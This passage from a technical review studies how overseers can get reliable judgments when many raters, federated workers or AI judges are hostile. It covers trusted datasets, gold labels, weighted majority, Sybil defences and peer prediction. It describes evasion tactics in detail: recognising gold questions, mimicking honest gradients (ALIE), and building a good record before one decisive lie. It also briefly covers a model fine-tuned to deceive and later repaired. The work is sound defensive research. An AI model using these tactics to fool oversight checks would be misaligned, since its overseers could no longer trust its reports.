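Without step 3, the method could not tell the reliable raters from the impostors described earlier, who might favour items 4 and 5 as consistently as the reliable raters favour items 1 and 2. The manager rates after everyone else has finished, so hostile raters cannot adapt their answers to the manager's choices.

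Each rater's estimated selection can include at most a fifth of the items. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

Let β be the share of items the manager wants and ε the acceptable shortfall in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many items as raters, the required numbers of ratings are of the order of

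- 1/(βα³ε⁴) for each rater, and
- log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) for the manager.

The number of items that the manager and each rater must rate doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies each rater's work by eight but adds very little to the manager's, so the honest raters do most of the extra work when the crowd is more hostile. With α = 0.25, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the manager rates about 2,600 items and each rater about 3.2 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the bound for raters can probably be improved, while the manager's is already close to the minimum.

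Reliable raters only need to tend to agree with the manager when the manager considers one item clearly better than another. Raters who are right only 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question qualify, although the guarantee then allows a shortfall of up to six times ε. But their errors must be independent, so the guarantee does not cover reliable raters who share a misconception.

In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) considerably reduce the work needed for a different task, learning a rule that sorts items into two classes. Their method lets honest workers make some mistakes, whereas an earlier method for the same task required them to be perfect. If 20% of workers are honest and each errs at most 1% of the time, a wrong answer can get support from at most 80.2% of workers, made up of the hostile 80% and the 0.2% who are honest but mistaken. Any answer with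 more support must be right. When support is lower, the algorithm can ask a trusted expert for the true label and remove the workers who got it wrong, so hostile workers must either answer correctly or risk removal.

The number of questions the expert must answer depends on the honest fraction of the crowd, α, but not on the amount of data, and the crowd's total work is only a constant multiple of what error-free labelling would need. However, the proof requires the honest workers' error rate to be below α/16. If 80% of the crowd is hostile, honest workers must be right more than 98.75% of the time on every item, which few people could manage on difficult judgments.

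### Training with a small trusted dataset

In distributed learning, the server can use a trusted set to compute an update of its own and compare the workers' updates with it. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust* (a different group from the one behind RE-PO), developed an influential version of this approach:

1. The server computes an update from about 100 trusted examples.
2. It measures the cosine of the angle between each worker's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
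3. That number becomes the worker's trust score, except that negative scores become zero.
4. The server rescales every worker's update to the length of its own and takes the average, weighted by trust score.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). An honest worker sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a score of 0.8. A hostile worker sends (−10, 0) and gets a score of zero. A subtler one sends (6, −8), whose cosine with the server's update gives it a score of 0.6. The server scales this update down to (0.6, −0.8). The average, weighted by score, is about (0.71, 0).

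The subtle attacker cancelled the honest worker's contribution to the second parameter but could not reverse its contribution to the first. Updates count only if they point at least partly in the server's direction, so their average does too, however many workers are hostile. The trusted set therefore prevents attackers from reversing a step, but they can still push the model at right angles to the server's direction.

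In tests on MNIST with 60% of the workers hostile, FLTrust had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. The attackers knew the method and chose their updates to do as much damage as possible. On a version of MNIST in which workers held different mixtures of digits, training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust when nobody attacked, so the workers contributed a great deal that the trusted set lacked. FLTrust was less robust on some other data, such as phone sensor readings, where it matched unattacked averaging only up to a hostile share of about 40%.

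The trusted set must also resemble the real task. Cao and colleagues tested this on the uneven version of MNIST by drawing a growing share of the trusted set from a single class. In the attacked runs, 20% of the workers were hostile.

| Share of trusted examples from one class | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
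| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing among ten digits. A badly biased trusted set made the system fail even though four fifths of the workers were honest. Krum, which uses no trusted data, had an error rate of 10% under the same attack, but an attack designed for Krum raised that to 91%.

Shestakov and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 with a method called Grad-BANT, which also scores workers by their agreement with a trusted gradient but smooths the weights over time. Ten workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and six of them reversed their labels as in the MNIST test by Yin and colleagues. A model trained on 100 trusted images alone reached an accuracy of at most 0.287. For federated training with 100 trusted images, the paper's text gives an accuracy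 of 0.894, but its detailed results show a best accuracy of 0.844 and a drop to 0.683 by the last round. By either account, training with the mostly hostile group was far more accurate than training on the trusted images alone.

A larger trusted set hardly raised the best accuracy but made training more stable. With 1,500 images, the final accuracy was 0.835. The range of classes in the set mattered more than its size. When the 1,500 images covered only five of the ten classes, the final accuracy was 0.636, and when they covered two, accuracy never rose above 0.16.

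The same researchers compared several methods under label flipping and ALIE attacks. In ALIE, hostile workers send the average of the honest gradients with a small shift that stays within the normal spread of those gradients.

| Method | Trusted data | Best accuracy, 60% flip labels | Best accuracy, 60% use ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 0.276 | 0.145 |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | No | 0.897 | 0.143 |
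| FLTrust | Yes | 0.704 | 0.100 |
| Grad-BANT | Yes | 0.862 | 0.539 |

Centred clipping limits how far any gradient can move the model, and bucketing first averages gradients in small random groups. This combination did best against label flipping, without using any trusted data. No method without trusted data can be safe against every hostile majority, so label flipping is a weak test of whether a defence can withstand one. Under ALIE, the hostile gradients resemble honest ones closely enough to be similar to the trusted gradient too, and FLTrust did no better than guessing.

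In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), each worker sends a complete updated model, and the server measures the model's error on the trusted set instead of checking the direction of the update. An algorithm then splits the workers into a low-error and a high-error group, and the server averages the models in the low-error group. If five models have errors of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 2.1 and 2.4, the server keeps the first three. The server doesn't need to know how many workers are hostile, and in principle one honest worker is enough.

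A simplified version, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest error on the trusted set, shows why. Suppose every model's error on the trusted set is within δ of its true error. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted set as any honest worker's model, so its true error is at most 2δ higher. But δ is small only if the trusted set is large and representative. An attacker could also submit a model that works well on ordinary examples but fails on a rare kind that the trusted set lacks.

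### Gold labels in reward learning

Reward learning needs very few gold labels if they only have to show which of two opposite readings is correct. The model behind TriTrust-PBRL leaves two readings, (*R*, α) and (−*R*, −α). Suppose the correct reading agrees with each gold comparison 90% of the time, so the other agrees 10% of the time. A majority of five independent gold comparisons will then favor the correct reading about 99% of the time. A few gold labels could probably have corrected TriTrust-PBRL even in the test where three of its four raters were inverted.

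Screening individual raters takes more trusted labels. An overseer can mix *gold questions*, whose answers are already known, into each rater's ordinary work. By Hoeffding's bound, 26 gold questions are enough to distinguish a rater who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 20% of the time, with 99% confidence. Distinguishing the 80% rater from one who guesses takes 103. Even the easier test requires 26,000 answers to screen 1,000 raters.

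Steinhardt and colleagues object that gold questions, which have answers stored in advance, suit only some kinds of work. A paragraph can have several equally good translations, so a rater who departs from the stored answer may not be wrong. Students who grade one another's coursework may also collude to raise their marks. The researchers therefore have the manager judge items afterwards instead of preparing an answer key.

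Gold labels can also correct a large supply of cheap ones. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People have labelled another 100 pairs, and on those the judge prefers the longer answer 72% of the time while the people prefer it 60% of the time. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human figure and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the small sample:

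60% + (70% − 72%) = 58%.

If both sets of pairs come from the same source, the adjustment averages zero, so the judge's tendency to favor long answers does not bias the estimate. Some training methods apply the same correction to gradients.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) argues that requiring zero bias wastes information. With *n* human labels, the expected squared error of an unbiased gradient estimate is at least *S*/*n*, however many model labels the developer adds. *S* is the part of the variation in the human-label gradients that the model labels cannot predict.

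ABC-Align instead combines three gradients:

*a* × (human labels) + *b* × (model labels on new items) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (model labels on the human-labelled items).

The bias of the result is (1 − *a*)*B*, where *B* is the bias of the model labels alone. Earlier methods fix *a* at 1. Frankel and colleagues show that, with unlimited model labels, the best choice is

*a* = *B*²/(*B*² + *S*/*n*),

which reduces the expected squared error to *a* × *S*/*n*. Suppose *S*/*n* = 0.01. If the model labels are nearly unbiased, with *B* = 0.05, the best *a* is 0.2 and the error is 0.002, a fifth of what an unbiased method could achieve. If *B* = 0.5, the best *a* is 0.96 and almost nothing changes. A developer doesn't know *B* in advance, so ABC-Align uses the human-labelled items to adjust *a* and *b* during training.

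Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that mix the two kinds of label, in experiments up to the scale of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The method handles biased judges better than inverted ones, which tend to report the reverse of what people prefer. The ideal *b* can be negative for an inverted judge, but the version for reward models and DPO restricts *b* to zero or more, so it can ignore the judge's labels but can't use them by flipping them.

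### How gold labels fail

Everything above depends on the gold labels being a fair and accurate test of the sources, and this can go wrong in several ways.

Hostile raters may recognise the gold questions. Suppose an inverted rater, who is right 10% of the time on ordinary items, spots 80% of the gold questions and answers those correctly. The rater's measured accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%, enough to pass an 80% cut-off, so the overseer would trust that rater more than if there had been no test. Raters are likely to recognise the questions when an overseer reuses a small stock of them or takes them from a published benchmark that an AI judge may have seen in training. The best protection, used by Steinhardt and colleagues, is to collect all the reports first and then choose at random which items to check.

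The gold questions may also be easier than the real work, because overseers can label easy items with confidence. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. On a gold set that is 90% easy items, the judge scores 88.5%. If 80% of the real items are hard, the judge is right only 43% of the time and misleads more often than it helps. Zhang and Martinez found the same pattern in AI judges. ABC-Align has this weakness too, since it measures the bias of the model labels on the items that people have labelled. If those items are unusually easy, the method will underestimate *B* and rely too heavily on the model.

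Wrong gold labels do limited harm if the errors are random. In the example with five candidates, an error rate *e* shrinks the correct candidate's lead from 0.4 to 0.4(1 − 2*e*).

| Gold labels that are wrong | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75 |
| 10% | 118 |
| 25% | 300 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the people who write the gold labels tend to mistake confident answers for correct ones, a candidate with the same weakness may match the labels better than the right candidate does. More gold labels would then make the overseer more confident in the wrong choice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned trusted set may defeat FLTrust and suggest that the company's employees create it. This protects against outsiders, but an insider could still corrupt the set, and employees may all make the same mistakes.

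### When the truth comes out after each decision

Sometimes the overseer doesn't need to prepare gold labels because later events supply them. A weather forecast, for example, can be checked the next day. If the outcome is revealed after every decision, one good source among many is enough, and nobody has to know in advance which one it is.

The simplest case has 1,000 sources, one of which is never wrong. The overseer follows the majority of the sources that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever that majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining sources drop out, so the overseer makes at most nine mistakes, even if the other 999 sources conspire.

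Since real sources all make mistakes, the overseer should reduce their influence gradually instead of excluding them. This is the idea behind *weighted-majority* methods, which computer scientists study under the name of learning from expert advice. A randomised version works like this:

1. Give each of *N* sources a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
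3. When the truth comes out, multiply the weight of every source that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

To see how well this performs, follow the total weight over *T* rounds. If the best source makes *M* mistakes, its final weight is e^(−η*M*), and the total must be at least that much. The total also shrinks whenever the overseer is likely to err, because that is when sources with a lot of weight are wrong. If *E* is the overseer's expected number of mistakes, the final total is at most *N* exp(−η*E* + η²*T*/8). Combining the two limits gives

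*E* ≤ *M* + ln(*N*)/η + η*T*/8.

A large η makes the last term large and a small one makes the middle term large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln(*N*)/*T*), which gives

*E* ≤ *M* + √(*T* ln(*N*)/2).

With 1,000 sources and 10,000 decisions, each error reduces a source's weight by about 7%, and the overseer can expect to make at most about 186 more mistakes than the best source. If the best source is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer can expect to be wrong at most 11.9% of the time.

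Extra accounts help an attacker little here. With a million sources instead of a thousand, the overseer's extra loss rises only from 186 to 263. The overseer can also use inverted sources by adding, for each real source, an imaginary one that always gives the opposite answer. A reliably wrong source is then as useful as a reliably right one. Adding the opposites doubles the number of sources to 2,000 and raises the extra loss to 195.

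Suppose two sources always disagree and, instead of choosing at random in step 2, the overseer follows a fixed rule that an attacker can predict. If the attacker controls both sources' reports, it can make the overseer err every time, even though one of the two sources must be right at least half the time. Random choice prevents this as long as the sources commit to their reports before the overseer draws.

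The method also needs many decisions. Over 100 decisions with 1,000 sources, the bound allows about 19 extra mistakes, or nearly one in five. It assumes that the overseer learns the truth whatever the decision was, which is often false. A moderator who deletes a comment may never find out whether it would have done any harm.

Finally, the guarantee counts all mistakes equally. A hostile source can give good advice on thousands of minor questions, build up a large weight, and then lie about one critical decision. The method would afterwards record a single error and reduce the source's weight by 7%, which would not help if the decision was irreversible.

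## Raters whose identity or reliability is known

An overseer can learn the truth about particular items from gold labels or later outcomes. An overseer who has neither may still know that a particular rater, such as a moderator, is right more often than not. Ghosh and colleagues show that one such rater can determine the orientation for an entire crowd. The overseer doesn't need to know exactly how accurate that rater is, or anything about the others.

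### How one known rater fixes the sign

The algorithm, *Spectral-Rating*, starts from a table with a row for each of *T* items and a column for each of *n* raters. A thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1. If *q_t* is the true quality of item *t* (+1 or −1) and *p_i* is the chance that rater *i* is right, the average rating is

*q_t* *p_i* − *q_t*(1 − *p_i*) = *q_t*(2*p_i* − 1).

Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 10% of the time. Their average ratings are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8 for a good item, and −0.8, −0.2 and 0.8 for a bad one. Every row of the expected table is therefore the same list of numbers or its negative. This makes the table *rank one*, meaning that it is the product of one list for the items and one list for the raters. The list for the items gives their quality, which is what the overseer wants to find.

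Real votes scatter around these averages, so the algorithm compares items in pairs. For items *s* and *t*, it counts the raters who rated both alike and subtracts the number who rated them differently. The expected score is *κ* *q_s* *q_t*, where

*κ* = sum of (2*p_i* − 1)² over all raters.

This *κ* measures the raters' competence and is unrelated to the robustness coefficient in distributed learning. In the example, *κ* = 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 1.32. Inverted raters also increase *κ*, because someone who is wrong about two good items still gives them the same rating.

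The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. Compute the leading eigenvector *v* of the table of scores. This is a list with one number per item, and the products *v_s* *v_t* match the pattern of the scores as closely as possible.
2. Split the items into two groups, those with positive numbers and those with negative ones.
3. Compare the split with the known rater's votes. If the rater mostly approved the positive group and rejected the negative one, call the positive group good. Otherwise, reverse every verdict.

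In the table of five raters, the pair of answers 1 and 2 scores 5 because every rater gave both the same rating, while the pair of answers 1 and 3 scores −5. The eigenvector puts answers 1, 2 and 4 in one group and 3, 5 and 6 in the other. Because of the mirror symmetry, only the known rater's votes can show which group is good.

A mediocre rater is good enough for step 3. Suppose the known rater is right 60% of the time and the split is exactly correct. The algorithm chooses the wrong sign only if the rater is wrong on at least half of the items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

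exp(−2*T* × 0.1²) = exp(−0.02*T*),

which falls to 1% at about 230 items. The same calculation gives 15 items for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 23,000 for one who is right 51% of the time. The bound is cautious, and about 130 items would probably do for the 60% rater. But the split is rarely exact in practice. The lemma that Ghosh and colleagues prove allows for mistakes in it, and for the same rater and confidence it asks for about 1,060 items as well as a large crowd.

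The accuracy of the split depends on the average competence, *κ*/*n*. In simulations with 1,000 raters who each voted on about 5% of 5,000 items, the error rate fell to zero in at least 90% of runs once the average competence reached 0.3. A crowd in which everyone is right 77% of the time has an average competence of about 0.3.

### What hostile raters can do to Spectral-Rating

Inverted raters do no harm here, so a hostile rater who votes with a fixed accuracy does the most damage by voting at random.

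Colluding raters who choose every vote deliberately are much more dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues prove that *b* such raters add at most 6*b*/*κ* to the share of items that the algorithm gets wrong, where *κ* now counts only the other raters. If the others are right 90% of the time, about one hostile rater for every 19 honest ones raises the bound to 50%, the error rate of guessing.

This bound is probably pessimistic, but a larger minority could defeat the algorithm. Suppose there are 100 honest raters who are each right 80% of the time, so that *κ* = 36. Forty attackers all submit the same list of ratings, chosen by one coin toss per item. Their list has a weight of 40 in the table of scores, which exceeds *κ*, so with enough items the leading eigenvector follows it instead of the true quality. The known rater then chooses between the attackers' list and its reverse, which are both useless.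 An overseer could notice that the known rater agrees with the result only about half the time, but Spectral-Rating does not include this check. One known rater therefore replaces the honest majority only for choosing the sign, and the algorithm still needs a limit on coordinated raters.

Attackers may also want to change the verdict on a single item. Ghosh and colleagues analyse this with a second algorithm, which estimates each rater's accuracy *p* and then gives their later votes a weight of ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These weights are the best possible if everyone is sincere, but an attacker can gain a high weight by voting accurately until the important item arrives. A rater who has been right 95% of the time has a weight of 1.47, compared with 0.42 for one who has been right 70% of the time. On average, 100 honest raters with 70% accuracy cast 40 more right votes than wrong ones, with a combined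 weight of about 17. Thirteen attackers with the higher weight have a combined weight of 19 and will win more often than not. With equal weights they would almost always lose, so an overseer who fears this attack may prefer to cap the weights and accept less accurate verdicts on ordinary items.

### When one person can be many raters

All these limits are stated in terms of the number of raters, but on many websites one person can register as several. This is a *Sybil attack*, which Douceur analysed for computer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If a system tolerates a hostile share φ of identities and each hostile party can run *g* of them, it tolerates a hostile share of only about φ/*g* of the parties. For example, a protocol that tolerates a third of its servers being hostile tolerates only about one hostile party in thirty if each hostile party can run ten servers. If *g* has no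 limit, a threshold on the hostile fraction offers no protection. Digital signatures don't change this, because an attacker can create as many signing keys as it likes.

The simplest remedy is a central authority that checks each participant and issues one identity to each. Douceur examines whether a network can manage without such an authority. Its members could give every newcomer a puzzle that takes a computer a certain time to solve, but an attacker with ten times the minimum computing power can then pass as ten newcomers. The members must also send the puzzles to everyone at once, because otherwise the attacker can solve them one after another and collect any number of identities.

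Vouching by existing members fails in a similar way. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who already has three identities can admit as many more as they want. Douceur concludes that a large network cannot realistically prevent Sybil attacks without an authority. Researchers seem to have struggled to do without one. Of the 90 papers classified in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half either proposed certification or stated the problem without solving it.

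A company that hires its raters under contract can act as the authority itself, but one that collects thumbs up and thumbs down from the public usually cannot, so it often tries to make extra accounts expensive. This deters only attackers who value the result at less than the accounts cost, and that cost can fall quickly. Many sites ask new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that by 2010 human solutions were on sale for as little as one dollar per thousand, and that programs now solve these puzzles too.

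### Votes on a public leaderboard

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose the better of two answers. It hides the models' names until after the vote so that visitors judge only the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study made with the site's developers, found that hiding the names gives limited protection against manipulation. It estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change a chosen model's ranking if the site had no other defences.

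The estimate comes from an offline simulation that used the site's real voting records. Among the top five models, moving one by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 hostile votes, depending on the model. The leading model had 14,514 votes, and 557 hostile ones were enough to push it into second place. Rankings are easier to attack than yes-or-no verdicts because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores, so even a small hostile minority can reverse their order.

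The study proposes several defences:

- Visitors could log in through an email, social media or phone account, which would make each extra identity cost more.
- A limit on votes per account would force an attacker to use more accounts. At ten votes each, 1,000 votes require 100 of them.
- The site could look for accounts whose votes differ too much from those of ordinary visitors.

In tests, the last defence caught careless attackers but missed those who copied the public ranking in all the votes they did not care about. Adding random noise to the published scores made these attackers detectable but the leaderboard less accurate. According to the study, no defence would stop someone rich enough to hire many real people. The developers knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the ranking, and they had bot protection and voting limits before the study began.

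An attacker may not need a Sybil attack when a company trains on feedback from its users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that feedback from a single ordinary user can lastingly change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

### Trust that spreads from known members

An overseer can give new identities almost no weight until somebody trustworthy vouches for them. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents such a system for file-sharing networks, where some members (*peers*) were hostile and offered fake files. Each peer divides its trust among the peers that have sent it good files. A peer's overall score depends on how much trust it receives and on the scores of the peers that give it.

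In EigenTrust, a peer's score is the share of time that an imaginary visitor spends there while wandering through the network. The visitor chooses each next peer in proportion to how much the current peer trusts it. A hostile group can trap the visitor if its members trust only one another. EigenTrust prevents this by sending the visitor back, with probability *a* at each step, to one of a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's founders.

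Suppose that honest peers mistakenly give 5% of their trust to the hostile group. With *a* = 0, the visitor eventually enters the group and never leaves, so the group ends up with all the trust. With *a* = 0.2, the group's share *h* satisfies

*h* = 0.8 × [*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*)],

which gives *h* = 1/6. The share is the same whether the group has ten members or ten thousand, as long as the honest peers do not give it more trust. Extra identities are therefore of little use in themselves.

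In simulations with 40% hostile peers, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust, around 10% were fake, and about half of those came from honest peers' mistakes. Kamvar and colleagues report good results with up to 70% hostile peers, but those simulations assume the network computes the scores correctly. In the full design, several peers compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group of more than 40% could influence the outcome. Even a small hostile group can do great damage if one of its members is among the pre-trusted peers.

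New peers also need a chance to prove themselves, so EigenTrust directs 10% of downloads to peers whose trust score is zero. An attacker who keeps creating new identities can take over most of that share and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making identities harder to create, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA for each one.

### Limiting what a new rater can change

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) give newcomers very little influence and let them earn more. They consider a system that uses other people's ratings to predict how much a particular user will like an item. When that user later rates the item, the system can work out whether each earlier rating improved or worsened its prediction.

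A rater can then harm the next prediction by at most the total good they have done so far plus a small allowance, *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of identities the designer expects an attacker to have and *c* is the total damage the designer will accept. If *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, a newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.001. A rater whose past contributions add up to 0.5 can do at most 0.501 units of harm, so their net effect is never worse than −0.001. A thousand such accounts can together do at most one unit of net damage.

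This guarantee does not require an honest majority. The anchor is the user whose later ratings show which predictions were right, so the method would not work for raters whose judgments nobody can ever check.

The drawback is that the system ignores some information from honest newcomers. The amount lost grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. To see why, suppose that each useful rating doubles a rater's permitted influence. Growing from 0.001 to 1 then takes ten ratings, and growing from one millionth to 1 takes twenty. Resnick and Sami prove that every system with this kind of guarantee must lose a similar amount in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish a well-informed newcomer from a lucky guesser. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of identities.

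*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* extends the idea of limited damage to communities whose members have different tastes. Its protocol limits the harm each malicious or incompetent user can do. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so the overseer does not have to decide which group has the right preferences.

### Personhood credentials

A system that limits the harm each identity can do still needs to limit the number of identities, and one way is to check that each belongs to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who. Each issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder has a different pseudonym on every service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer cooperate. The design assumes that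 AI systems cannot appear in person or break modern cryptography.

The limit applies per issuer, so a site that accepts credentials from five issuers may admit the same person five times. Adler and colleagues also warn that people without credentials could lose access to services and that issuers could gain too much power.

As of late 2026, these credentials are far from universal. The largest scheme that Porcelli lists is World, which scans people's irises and by its own count has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that World made its app much more widely available in October 2026, but that people still needed a scan at one of its devices to prove they were human. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World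 launched tools for banks in the same month, though the launch is little evidence of how many banks will use them.

Governments may reach more people, because European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, with identification data that is unique to each person within that state. Porcelli proposes that an issuer check the wallet once and give its holder a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend at websites. The issuer does not exist yet, and the limit will hold only once wallets stop people from approaching the issuer under several pseudonyms.

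None of this works for AI raters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can copy an AI agent at almost no cost, so there is no equivalent for agents of a proof that depends on a human body. The paper suggests identifying the model or its operator instead, or requiring a deposit for each agent.

| Remedy | What the overseer relies on | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | The authority issues one identity per party | Deceive the authority or pay real people |
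| Cost per identity | An attack costs more than it is worth | Pay the cost |
| Pre-trusted peers | The chosen peers are honest and honest peers rarely trust hostile ones | Earn trust from honest peers and pass it on |
| Influence limits | Later ratings show who was right, and the number of identities has a limit | Spend earned influence on one important item |
| Personhood credentials | Each issuer gives one credential per person | Rent credentials from other people |

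### Identity, track record and honesty

Authentication gives a rater a *stable identity*. A *track record* also requires that someone has checked the rater's past reports against the truth, for example with gold questions. *Honesty* means that the rater will also report truthfully on the next item, even if lying would benefit them. Checking the passport of B1, one of the five raters in the table, would establish only B1's identity, and B1's block could still be the hostile one.

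Some personhood schemes do not allow a track record. Under Porcelli's proposal, a site cannot link one person's visits across sessions. This protects readers' privacy, but a rater's past accuracy cannot count for or against them. The credentials that Adler and colleagues describe give each person a lasting pseudonym on each service, so a site can build a record without learning anyone's name.

Real people can also sell their votes. Resnick and Sami mention a market in which promoters paid users of Digg, a website that ranked news articles by votes, to rate the promoters' articles highly. Porcelli describes a similar problem at Idena, which used live tests to confirm that its members were human. Some members rented out their accounts, so other people controlled identities that had passed the test.

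Attackers can use a good record to do harm. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 hostile peers among 53 honest ones. The hostile peers sent some good files to earn trust, and they did the most damage when half of their files were good. At that level, 28% of all downloads were fake. In another version of the attack, some hostile peers, whom the researchers call spies, sent only good files, so checking those files would not have exposed them. The spies passed the trust they earned to partners who sent only fake files. This division of work let the attackers spread 5,000 fake files by supplying about 400 good ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer mixed the two.

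Like weighted-majority methods, EigenTrust gives little protection against rare but serious lies. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop a peer that sends one virus for every 99 good files. Influence limits have the same weakness because they restrict only the total harm a rater can do. A rater's past record is therefore a reasonable basis for many small decisions, but a decision that is hard to reverse needs its own check.

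Even an honest person's rating may not be their own. Porcelli deliberately lets people have a program act for them within their quota, and notes that a machine may have made a page that a person vouches for. Similarly, a rater could paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The overseer would still see a verified person with a stable account and perhaps an excellent record.

When raters copy an AI model, the crowd's verdict can become less accurate even if the average rater becomes more accurate. Suppose 100 independent raters are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is almost always right. Then 60 of them start copying one AI model that is right 80% of the time. Average accuracy rises to 76%, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time because those 60 votes decide every outcome. Spectral-Rating would also follow the model, because 60 identical votes outweigh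 40 independent ones. Unusually close agreement might alert the overseer, but accurate raters also agree with one another, so the overseer would need to know what independent raters' mistakes normally look like.

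## Methods that use only the pattern of the reports

Some methods use no gold labels, later outcomes or known raters, and instead infer the truth from how reports relate to one another. Because of the mirror symmetry, the reports alone can't show which direction is honest, so each method adds an assumption. *Peer prediction* assumes that the other sources report honestly. *Unsupervised elicitation* assumes that truth is the most prominent consistent pattern in what an AI model has learned. *Bridging* assumes that something is probably sound if people who usually disagree both approve of it.

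### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction rewards a source for how well its report helps predict another source's report. If two raters have both read an answer carefully, one rater's verdict should help predict the other's.

A common version uses logarithms. An *expert*, who may be a person or a program, estimates the probability of rater 2's report before and after seeing rater 1's. Rater 1 then receives

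log P(rater 2's report, given rater 1's report) − log P(rater 2's report).

The payment is positive if rater 1's report made rater 2's actual report look more likely.

Suppose that half of all answers are good and that each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Without rater 1's report, the expert gives each possible report from rater 2 a probability of 0.5. With it, the expert gives the matching report 0.68 and the other 0.32. Using natural logarithms, rater 1 earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 for a match and loses 0.45 for a mismatch. If rater 2 is honest, rater 1 can expect the following:

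| Rater 1's strategy | How often the reports match | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always say "good", or guess | 50% | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite | 32% | −0.21 |

Each rater does best by being honest if the other is honest. Honest reporting is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither rater can gain by changing strategy alone. But there are other equilibria, including every row of the next table. The last column assumes that the expert has learned how the two raters behave and adjusted the probabilities to fit.

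| What both raters do | Average payment, original probabilities | Average payment, adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Report the opposite | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Always say "good" | 0.31 | 0 |
| Guess at random | −0.07 | 0 |
| Say "good" if the answer is long | 0.31 | 0.69 |

With the original probabilities, two raters who always say "good" earn more than four times as much as honest ones, because they always match. Adjusting the probabilities removes this advantage, because once the expert knows that rater 2 always says "good", rater 1's report adds nothing to the prediction and earns nothing.

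Adjustment doesn't help against two raters who both report the opposite of what they think. Their reports carry as much information about each other as honest reports do, so they earn as much as honest raters. Adjustment also makes the problem in the last row worse. If half the answers are long, raters who judge by length give reports that always match each other but vary from answer to answer, and they earn ten times as much as honest raters.

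*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this payment rule to language models. It proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs about how honest answers relate to each other, that the experts also earn rewards for accurate predictions, and that each participant's report depends only on their own opinion. Because of the last assumption, the proof does not cover the raters who judge by length. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if there are many participants and experts from the same population. Neither theorem covers participants who collude.

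### Peer prediction with language models

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it without using any correct answers:

1. Four copies of the model answered each question, one of them under instructions to deceive.
2. SmolLM-135M, a model with only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training for the task, acted as the expert. Each answer's score depended on how much it helped SmolLM-135M predict the other answers.
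3. The researchers used DPO to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the one with the higher score.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

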